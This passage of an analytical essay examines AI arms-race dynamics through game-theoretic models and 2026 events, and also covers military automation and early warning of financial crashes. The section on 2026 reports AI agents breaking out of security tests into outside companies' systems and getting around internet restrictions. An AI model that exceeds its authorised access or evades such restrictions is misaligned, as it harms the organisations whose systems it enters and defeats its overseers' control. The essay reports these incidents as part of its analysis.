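Armed forces have delegated the most decisions to machines where people have the least time to act. Air and missile defences have automatic modes that choose and fire on incoming weapons under human supervision. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, heavily automated American Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members. In Ukraine, some drones can steer themselves through the last part of an attack after jamming cuts the link to the operator who chose the target.

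In larger-scale targeting, AI mostly makes suggestions. Rivera and colleagues describe Project Maven, a US programme that analyses drone images and video to identify possible targets. They also cite a report that the Defense Department was testing five language models for military planning in 2023. Two years later, Elbaum and Panter wrote that the US government was already using such models to plan for scenarios and suggest courses of action. A January 2023 Defense Department directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a standard that does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

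Human approval can involve little judgement. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants and said that its analysts examined each target independently. If the report is right, a person remained formally in charge but didn't have time to question the system's output, as Petrov did. Rivera and colleagues raise the same concern about language models, whose advice overworked commanders might come to follow with little thought.

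### Human control and crisis communication

Nuclear-armed states have been more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons than over other weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some such commitment, all except Israel and North Korea.

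The 2024 statement was politically important but had no means of verification, and it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could keep sole authority to launch while AI systems interpret satellite data, estimate the enemy's intentions and draw up options. A ban on automated launch would not have prevented the false alarm that Petrov faced, because a person already had to decide whether to launch.

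In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the White House announced a US-China communication channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet again by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi called for AI to remain under human control. InfoCom's Greek-language report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two sides would share.

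In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected that a likely trigger for using the channel would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

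As of 10 November, the US-China channel for AI incidents was still only a plan, according to EconoTimes' report on a speech by US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as also expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command".

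A communication channel between officials would help most when one side knows that its action was unintended and the other does not, which is the problem behind Payne's accident rule. A message saying that the action was unintended could stop a retaliatory strike. But an attacker could send the same message to gain time, so the sender would need to back it up, for instance by recalling nearby forces. A channel also would not reduce the peacetime pressure to delegate, and messages would arrive too late in an exchange that lasts only seconds.

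A crisis hotline works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. According to the Pentagon, China declined the call.

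## Whether the race to build advanced AI is an attractor

The pressure that could lead two armies to hand decisions to machines may also act on the companies and governments that build AI. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

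To call the race an attractor is to claim that every developer would rather slow down together with the others than race, but that each keeps racing because it expects the others to. If so, a developer that slows down for a while will speed up again. AI systems keep improving during the race, so their capability does not settle at any level. The pace of development could settle, or the amount of risk that developers accept to keep up.

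A race to build advanced AI is a stag hunt, in which each developer does best by slowing down if the others do and racing if they race. This holds only if developers believe that racing could cause a disaster that would hurt them too, because otherwise they have no selfish reason to slow down. If they could see at once whether their rivals had slowed down, they would not have to guess.

### How much safety competition leaves

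*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, is one of the earliest formal models of the race, and it has a single resting point. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

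Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than losing. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut adds a risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ / (e·n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety.

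This is a Nash equilibrium, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach it by repeatedly cutting safety a little in response to one another. A calculation for two teams, with μ and e both set to 1, supports this. If the teams start at full safety and take turns choosing the best reply to each other, they choose about 0.82, 0.70, 0.62 and 0.57, and approach 0.5. If they start at 0.2, the first reply is 0.4 and they climb towards 0.5. The risky level is therefore the only attractor, so a temporary agreement to take more care would wear off, as in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

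*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models how behaviour evolves in a population of developers. Developers compete in pairs and tend to copy whoever does better. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one but loses everything with probability p. Some developers start out safe and then copy their rival's last move, but this strategy has little effect on the results when the prize is near.

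Suppose the final prize is close and far larger than anything earned on the way. Let s be the speed of unsafe developers relative to safe ones, and p the probability that an unsafe developer loses its winnings. Counting the prize as 1 and adjusting for speed, two safe developers get 1/2 each and two unsafe ones get s(1 − p)/2 each. When an unsafe developer competes with a safe one, the unsafe one gets s(1 − p) and the safe one gets nothing. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, developers do better when all are safe, as long as p is above 1 − 1/s, or 33 per cent. But safe behaviour tends to win out only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 per cent. Between these values, unsafe development tends to spread even though all developers would do better if they were all safe.

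That middle range contains two different games. When the risk p is below 67 per cent, an unsafe developer does better even if all the others are safe, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Above 67 per cent, a safe population can resist a few unsafe newcomers, and the game is a stag hunt. At a risk of 70 per cent, safety spreads only if about 82 per cent of developers already practise it. At a risk of 90 per cent, it spreads if 18 per cent do. In this model, racing and safety are both stable only if the risk from cutting corners is above 67 per cent.

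Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps in the middle range of risk. At higher risks developers already act safely without it, and at lower risks it slows down work whose benefits outweigh its dangers. However, their measure of welfare counts only what the developers gain and lose. If a disaster would mainly hurt bystanders, regulation could be worthwhile at much lower risks.

Which developers dominate also depends on how long the race is expected to last. At a risk of 60 per cent, unsafe developers dominate when the prize is near, and safe ones dominate when it is so remote that steady earnings matter more than winning. Developers who come to believe that the finish is near may therefore start cutting corners even though the technology has not changed. In some long races, encouraging developers to take more risk would raise their welfare.

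### When a government would rather pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a government would pause out of self-interest. In its model, two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything). Racing improves a state's chance of building it first, but a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that hurts both states.

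The result depends on four quantities. The capability gap is the first state's lead. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where it does not matter who wins, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The higher the technological uncertainty, σ, the less the gap predicts the outcome. The cost of catastrophe, C, is measured relative to the value of winning safely, which is 1.

Suppose the two states are equal, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, so a joint pause is worth 0.5 to each. If only one races, it wins about 82 per cent of the time. A racer's win is safe 85 per cent of the time and otherwise brings a loss of C, so racing against a pausing rival is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This falls below 0.5 when C is above about 1.6, which makes pausing the better choice. Against a racing rival, pausing is better only when C is above about 8.9. The table gives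 one state's payoff at three values of C.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race | Pause | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Pause | Race | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Race | Race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each state races whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause. When C is 3, each does best by matching the other, as the claim about the race requires. At that value, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 48 per cent likely to pause. When C is 10, each state should pause even if its rival races.

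Most people would presumably think human extinction is far more than ten times as bad as winning the race is good. A government that held this view and accepted the 15 per cent figure would pause alone. Governments that keep racing may believe that the risk is much smaller, or that a pause would not reduce it. If so, their expectations of each other are not what keeps them racing, and better evidence about the risk would do more to persuade them to pause than reassurance that others will pause too.

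The thresholds fall if losing matters less, to about 0.8 and 5.9 when W is 0.7. A large lead can make the two countries act differently. If the gap is 0.2 and W is back at 1, the leader pauses and the laggard races whenever C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Opponents of an American pause fear that China would race in this way.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the founding of AI safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. But Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so official concern has not consistently grown. Two of the paper's seven authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. This is a reason to check the choice of evidence, though it does not affect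 the algebra. The model also has only one round, so neither state can respond if the other breaks a pause.

### How soon rivals notice

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can respond to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only while the leading firm's AI is ahead of what safety research can handle. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's AI improves. "Pacing" means keeping AI development level with safety research.

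In the simplest case, the hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) is the same however far AI is ahead of safety. If both firms race, their profits grow faster than under joint pacing by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is below this, the extra growth outweighs the danger, and lasting joint pacing is not an equilibrium. But a firm that holds back while its rival races loses (1 − g)α in growth, so racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds that higher figure.

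With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. When the hazard is between them, joint racing and joint pacing are both equilibria, so either can persist. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. At a hazard of 0.45, the firms race before this change, but mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium after it. Funding safety research can therefore change the incentive to race as well as make a given AI system less dangerous.

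So far we have assumed that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. In reality, firms use new models internally before releasing them. If a firm's rival learns of an advance only after a lag L, the firm can secretly break a pacing agreement and build a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival responds, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races.

Pacing can survive longer lags when the hazard is higher. With the original values, and firms that discount future profits at a rate of 3 per unit of time, the longest lag is about 0.09 units at a hazard of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. For scale, a firm at full speed would multiply its profits by about 7 in one unit if its rival stood still. At every lag, it remains an equilibrium for both firms to race.

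Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and follow its unreleased models. This appears to conflict with the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which information increases the risk. With μ and e as before, the risk for two teams rises from 50 to 67 per cent when they know their own or everyone's capabilities. With full information, a leader cuts safety when it sees a rival close behind. But those teams choose a safety level only once, so they cannot use information to punish a broken agreement. An evaluator could avoid much of the problem by reporting only whether a company is within an agreed limit, not how close it is to its rivals.

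In the model, safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. But if the most useful safety research requires access to the newest AI systems, a pause could slow it too, and pacing would gain less time than it does in the model.

### Restraint between states, by trust or by sabotage

Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States and China are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They adopt two assumptions made by people who favour racing: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this. A rival facing permanent defeat might then attack the project before it is finished. An AI capable of defeating a superpower would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would gain enormous power over their fellow citizens, which could end democracy in the winning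 country. Given these dangers, both governments should prefer joint restraint.

In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their argument requires a state to get 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, so even unreliable verification would be enough. These payoffs are invented, though, and the C = 3 example above requires a 48 per cent chance. Katzke and Futerman also describe a government that would race because it thinks its own project has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, thinks holding back would give China a 20 per cent chance of succeeding first, and regards the two outcomes as equally bad.

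Their argument is weaker if AI improves gradually. Other countries could then catch up before anyone gained a decisive advantage, which would remove much of the reason to race and also much of the reason to stop. Commercial development would continue, and a treaty would have to distinguish it from the forbidden project. That may be difficult if companies train their most advanced models in the same data centres they use to serve ordinary customers.

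In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want many of the capabilities it would forbid and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. They propose deterrence by sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project. They could begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres and power supplies, and use missiles as a last resort.

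The threat would act as a balancing feedback, because a project that pulled further ahead would give rivals more reason to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this situation already exists by default, because large data centres are hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could attack it during construction. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend agreeing in advance which acts would provoke which response, placing data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. They do not want the standoff to last for decades.

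Deterrence requires each side to know what will provoke an attack. A nuclear strike is an obvious provocation, but no equally clear line separates an ordinary new AI model from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want it to be common knowledge that each side is ready to sabotage the other, yet they also recommend covert attacks that a victim could mistake for normal faults. A government that does not notice the sabotage will not be deterred by it, and one that expects sabotage may mistake a hardware failure for an attack and retaliate.

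The weaker side may also attack too early for fear of missing its chance. Katzke and Futerman warn that such an attack could start a war between nuclear powers, even if the attacker meant it to be limited. The proposal also depends on vulnerable targets. If developers learn to train the most advanced systems across many small sites, no single attack would stop them. A standoff in which both sides stayed ready to attack for years, and one mistake could start a war, might itself be a dangerous attractor.

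### What happened in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This closely matches the reasoning in the claim, because whether Anthropic would pause now depended on how close its rivals were. Spending also fit the claim. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about three-quarters more on capital projects in 2026 than in 2025, much of it on data centres.

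Over the summer, both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, suspended its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after another agent got around its internet restrictions. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

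These decisions show that developers can stop without waiting for their rivals. They are weaker evidence that the pressure to race has gone, because each company stopped after its own safety failure. A developer whose agents break into other companies' computers faces lawsuits and lost customers, so it may have reason to stop even if it expects everyone else to continue.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to "pace the frontier", or slow the most advanced work so that safety research could catch up. He proposed embedded evaluators, industry coordination and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also supported a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported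 that the four biggest AI labs had taken this position within nine hours. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

Developers in a stag hunt would probably make such statements, but the statements don't prove that they are in one. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to slow down and would lose nothing by promising to do the same. A company that is ahead may also favor a general slowdown because it could protect its position. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of the proposals have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. Embedded evaluators are better evidence of a real preference for restraint, because a company that planned to cheat would not want outsiders to see its unreleased models.

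*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition with China, the profit motive and opposition from Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic had both been preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Anthropic went ahead on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

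On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next flagship model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said the company needed stronger safeguards, that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it could last longer if the work was not finished. Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Hours after the announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human ability.

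Anthropic's six-week delay is the strongest evidence against an inescapable race, because a leading developer postponed its main project without an accident prompting it and without waiting for a joint agreement. But the delay was short. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling, and Anthropic said that smaller-scale research would make up some of the lost time. The delay does not show whether Anthropic would accept falling six months behind.

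### What the agreements bind

In September 2026 Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company signed a voluntary accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December they agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and said they would "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by that date. The White House listed no limit on the size of training runs, the pace of development or the release of models.

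An auditor could still make pacing easier by shortening the lag that Fudenberg and Koh identified. To do that, it would have to get its findings to rivals or a trusted intermediary quickly. An auditor that reports only to a company's board may make the company's models safer, but competitors would remain just as uncertain about what the company was building.

The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the United States and China announced in September commits them to talk. It may help them agree on tests or learn what the other side fears, but it does not limit what either country builds. A promise between American companies also cannot remove the argument that China will continue. The two negotiations depend on each other, because American companies are less likely to accept a long slowdown if they think Chinese developers will use it to catch up.

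### Whether the incentives changed

To tell whether a pause has changed the dynamics of the race or only interrupted it, we have to see whether the race resumes when the pause ends. OpenAI's August pause looks like an interruption, since the company restarted its largest run once it had strengthened its safeguards. By early December, Anthropic's delay had not ended, and embedded evaluators had not been in place long enough for anyone to tell whether they had changed anyone's behaviour.

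Laws and customers could both change companies' incentives. In his November essay, Amodei called for a federal law requiring companies to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. The law would let regulators block the release of a model that was too dangerous. He argued that only a law could ensure that everyone complied. Enforcement would reduce the gain from cheating, which a voluntary pause leaves intact. Huamani and Chan quote Nick Reese, a former US Homeland Security official, who suggested judging AI companies as people judge airlines, by whether they are on time and have avoided crashes. A company that expected to lose its customers after one serious failure would gain less from cutting corners.

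*Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible. It did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. The number of signatories had risen from 1,171 to 1,386 by mid-September, which suggests that many people inside the companies see the lack of such tools as an obstacle. The signatures don't show how their employers would behave if the tools existed.

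The events of 2026 therefore fit a competitive pressure that returns after interruptions, but they do not establish the exact attractor claimed. Developers could pause and restart in the same way whether they raced because they expected others to, raced for profit whatever others did, or considered the remaining risk acceptable. A verified slowdown by all the main developers would be a better test. If the slowdown held after the initial agreement lapsed, that would be evidence of a second resting state. If one company broke it as soon as it could do so undetected, the race would look more like a prisoner's dilemma.

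### Whether "arms race" is the right description

Some researchers think it is misleading to call AI development an arms race. Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was too small to meet the usual definition. Most AI development is commercial. Unlike a missile, which earns nothing for the country that builds it, a model can earn money for the company that sells access to it, and customers benefit when competition makes models better or cheaper.

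A company with many paying customers might keep building quickly even if all its competitors disappeared, just as a country with a large grievance term in Richardson's equations would keep arming even if its rival disarmed. The company's pace would then depend mainly on profit, and an agreement to calm mutual fears would do little to slow it. Fudenberg and Koh's model allows for this, since both firms earn more when both improve their AI at the same speed. Competition can still make them take risks that neither would take alone, but fear explains only part of their speed.

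The word "race" also suggests a finish line and one winner. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country can preserve a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. If AI spreads gradually through an economy, the country that uses it best may gain more than the one that builds the most advanced model first.

Talk of a race may also help to create one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that such talk could make cooperation harder even if no race was under way. In the C = 3 example, a government that thinks its rival is 55 per cent likely to pause should pause too. If speeches about an unstoppable rival lower that estimate to 40 per cent, the government should race, although no payoff has changed. The rival, seeing this, will think the government less likely to pause. Nobody has measured how strongly such rhetoric affects the decisions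 of AI developers or governments, and it cannot be what makes a company race if profit alone is enough to do so.

The competition would exist even if nobody called it a race. Anthropic's February policy referred explicitly to the company's lead over competitors, and the employees' statement described pressure on companies as well as countries. The criticism is most useful as a warning against treating every new model or data centre as a response to a rival, and against assuming that the rival would never stop.

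## Warning signs and ways out

To tell whether a market or a military balance is close to a tipping point, researchers look for signs in the small fluctuations that go on all the time. Testing it directly, by pushing it harder and harder until it fails to recover, could cause the collapse the test was meant to prevent.

### Why recovery slows near a threshold

In the worked equation dx/dt = x − x³ + c, the lower valley gets flatter as c approaches 0.385, so it pulls a displaced x back more weakly and x takes longer to return. This is called critical slowing down. It shows up in ordinary data because random shocks constantly displace x. When recovery is slow, each shock arrives before the effect of the last one has faded. The displacements add up, so x strays further from its resting value, and each measurement looks more like the one before.

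A simple model puts numbers on this:

x(t + 1) = q·x(t) + noise

Here x is the distance from the resting value, and q is the share of a displacement that remains one step later. If the noise has variance s², the variance of x settles at a value V that satisfies V = q²V + s², so V = s²/(1 − q²). With s² = 1, V is 1.33 when q is 0.5 and 5.26 when q is 0.9, about four times as large. The correlation between successive values, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, equals q, so it rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

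Of the two signs, only rising autocorrelation is specific to slowing. If the shocks double in size while q stays at 0.5, the variance also rises fourfold, even though the system is not slowing.

*From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn a trend of slowing recovery into a forecast. Close to a threshold like this one, the square of the recovery rate falls to zero in a straight line if the parameter moves steadily. Extending the line from measurements at c = 0 and c = 0.1 gives a collapse at about 0.34. Measurements at 0.2 and 0.3 give 0.37, which is closer to the true value. The method fails if the parameter changes course, the shocks are large or the data are sparse. Du Plessis and colleagues also insist that a forecast include a deadline, because nobody can refute a prediction that a system will tip at some unspecified time.

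### Larger swings without slower recovery

Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, looked for rising variance and rising autocorrelation in three American and two European share indices. For the Dow Jones index, they removed the long-term trend and tracked the remaining fluctuations through the year before each of the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. Variance rose strongly before all four crashes, but autocorrelation showed a weak trend or none. Results for the other indices were similar.

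They infer that the valley kept its shape while the shocks grew. Their model has the same form as the worked equation. When they increased only the noise, variance rose before the model jumped between states, but autocorrelation did not. By Kramers' law, even a moderate increase in noise can make such jumps far more frequent.

Guttal and colleagues then searched 115 years of the Dow for equally strong rises in variance and found 16. Nine came before a crisis and seven were false alarms. One of the nine came about three years early and another about five. If a useful warning has to come within a year of the crisis, only seven of the 16 qualify.

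Tu, D'Odorico and Suweis (2020), in *Critical slowing down associated with critical transition and risk of collapse*, also found rising variability but no trend in autocorrelation in cryptocurrencies around the boom and bust of 2017. Critical slowing down may not show up in prices, however, because traders profit from predictable price patterns and so tend to remove them. It might instead appear in borrowing or in the flow of orders.

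Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Where does the criticality live?*, tested this on seven crashes in bitcoin futures, including the record one of October 2025, when exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions. He repeated each test with 39 combinations of settings. Before the October crash, autocorrelation rose significantly in only four of the 39 for the price, but in 23 for the total value of open contracts and 29 for order flow. The pattern reversed in the crash of August 2024, with significant rises in 28 for the price and three for open contracts, which weakens the case that the warning lies in leverage.

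The price slowed in at least two-thirds of the settings before five of the seven crashes, but in almost none before the other two, which both followed sudden tariff news. Garcia Seuma suggests that the five built up gradually while the other two were simply shocks, but he formed this idea after seeing the results and has not tested it on other crashes. The variance of order flow fell before all six crashes with data, which was the only consistent pattern. As a group, the six differed clearly from 300 ordinary moments, but two of them looked unremarkable individually, so the signal would be a poor alarm.

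Other signals may work better. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* reports that links between European stock markets switched rapidly between clustered and unclustered patterns before market shifts. Researchers still need to measure how often such a detector raises false alarms.

### False alarms in the newer detectors

The false-alarm rate is the share of calm periods in which a detector raises an alarm. A detector that always raises an alarm will catch every crash, so a fair comparison tests detectors at the same false-alarm rate. In *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, Mullett (2026) set a target rate of 3 to 7 per cent and tested several statistical methods on market data from the 2018 volatility spike and the 2020 pandemic crash. None caught crashes at that rate. Autocorrelation raised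 alarms more often in calm segments than in crash segments, and Mullett's own detector never raised an alarm.

Machine learning has not clearly solved the problem. Neela (2025), in *Systemic Risk Radar*, trained a graph neural network on the correlations between shares. In tests on the dot-com crash and the 2008 crisis, it caught every crisis case, but the published scores are possible only if it also labelled every calm case a crisis. *Depth-Efficient Quantum Topological Data Analysis for Regime-Specific Detection of Financial Stress* (2026) tests a classifier based on the shape of market correlations. In the main test, it caught all ten periods of stress, but only 27.8 per cent of its alarms were right, which implies 26 false alarms. On the pandemic crash, it ranked calm and stressed periods almost exactly the wrong way round.

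| Detector | Alarms in calm periods | Alarms in crash or stress periods |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation | 5 of 38 (13%) | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Permutation entropy, a measure of irregularity | 14 of 38 (37%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Topological classifier | 26 of 54 (48%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Graph neural network, dot-com and 2008 | All | All |

These samples are small, and the periods often overlap, so the percentages are rough.

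The Bank for International Settlements has a more promising detector. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets* (2025) describes a neural network that uses over a hundred daily indicators to forecast the gap between the price of yen bought directly with euros and the price by way of dollars. In a healthy market, this gap should close within seconds. According to an article published by the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), the network indicated elevated risk before the banking turmoil of March 2023 but did not predict the disruption at the start of the pandemic. The article says that trouble is very likely to follow when the network forecasts it, but gives no false-alarm rate. *Real-time identification of the onset of financial rogue waves* (2026) describes a method for spotting peaks in volatility, but says that the method cannot predict crashes.

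Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if crashes are rare. Suppose a crash follows 20 of every 1,000 quarters, and a detector catches 80 per cent of crashes but also gives a warning in 10 per cent of the other quarters. It gives 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so about one warning in seven is right. Acting on a warning makes sense only if the action would prevent more than seven times as much harm in a real crash as it causes each time it is taken. A precaution that disrupts little, such as checking that emergency lending works, could pass that test, but closing a stock exchange probably would not.

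### Studying only the systems that collapsed

Researchers often test a warning sign by choosing famous collapses and examining the data just before them. Boettiger and Hastings showed how this can mislead in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012). They simulated animal populations that die out if they fall below a certain size. Conditions never changed, so no population was approaching a tipping point, but 266 of 1,000 collapsed by chance. Before collapsing, these populations were more likely than the rest to show rising variance and autocorrelation.

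A population crosses the ridge only after an unlikely run of shocks in the same direction. During such a run, each value resembles the last and lies further from the resting level, which looks like slowing down. When this warning appeared, the population was still likely to recover, as many others did after similar excursions, so its later collapse does not make the warning a success.

The remedy is to examine calm periods in the same way, as Guttal and colleagues did with 115 years of data and Garcia Seuma did with 300 ordinary moments. Repeated experiments are even better, but researchers can't repeat a historical event like the 1929 crash.

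A sudden shock may give no warning, because x recovers as quickly as ever until the push that carries it over the ridge. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025), a study of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation, notes that slowing-down indicators are ineffective when noise or rapid change causes the tipping, and that neural networks have done better. But Du Plessis and colleagues warn that such networks remain prone to false alarms in cases unlike their training data. A network might recognise an excursion that has already begun, or shocks that are growing, but it cannot predict a tariff announcement from the previous week's prices.

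Arms races provide far less data than markets. In the symmetric Richardson model, increasing the reaction strength from 0.20 to 0.29 raises the yearly q from about 0.90 to 0.99. An estimate of q from 40 annual budgets would typically be off by about 0.07, almost as much as that rise in q. The race to build advanced AI has an even shorter record, and its conditions change from year to year.

### Three ways out of a bad state

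If warnings are this unreliable, knowing how to leave a bad state matters more. One way is to push the system across the boundary and then stop pushing. Emergency lending might do this in a credit freeze, and a joint agreement might do it in a stag hunt.

Another way out is to change a parameter until the bad state disappears. In the worked equation, x then leaves the lower valley without a push, and c can return to its old value once x has passed zero. Reaching zero takes about 17 units of time at c = 0.4, just past the threshold, but only about 1.4 at c = 1. A strong measure held briefly can therefore take less total effort than a weak one held for a long time.

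Restoring the old conditions may not be enough, because of hysteresis. If a credit freeze works this way, lenders might stay away even after traders have regained all the capital they lost. Raising c part of the way reduces the push that x needs, so combining the two methods is often easier than relying on either alone.

The remaining way out is to change who interacts with whom. In the earlier stag hunt, restraint spread only if 75 per cent of the population practised it, because players met at random. Suppose instead that a player meets someone of the same type with probability a and a random member of the population otherwise. If a share p practise restraint, a restrained player meets another with probability a + (1 − a)p, and restraint spreads when this exceeds 0.75. At a = 0.7, the share needed falls from 75 to about 17 per cent. In the one-off prisoner's dilemma, where no temporary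 push could make restraint spread, this matching changes the advantage of restraint from −1 to 3a − 1, so restraint spreads from any starting share if a exceeds one-third.

Similar arithmetic applies to arms races. The three countries in the earlier example armed without limit because each reacted to both of the others. If two of them end their quarrel and stop reacting to each other, the race becomes stable, even though both still react to the third country as strongly as before. If each country has a grievance of 1, those two level off at 50 units of arms and the third at 70.

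This method is limited, though, because countries cannot choose their neighbours. AI developers could share chips, contracts or safety research only with companies that accept inspections. Careful companies would then deal mostly with one another, but they would still be exposed to a disaster caused by a company outside the group.

### How large a committed minority must be

A small group can sometimes push a larger one out of a stable state. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them at random into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members were paired at random, and both partners typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Participants saw only their own and their partners' choices, but every group soon agreed on one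 name.

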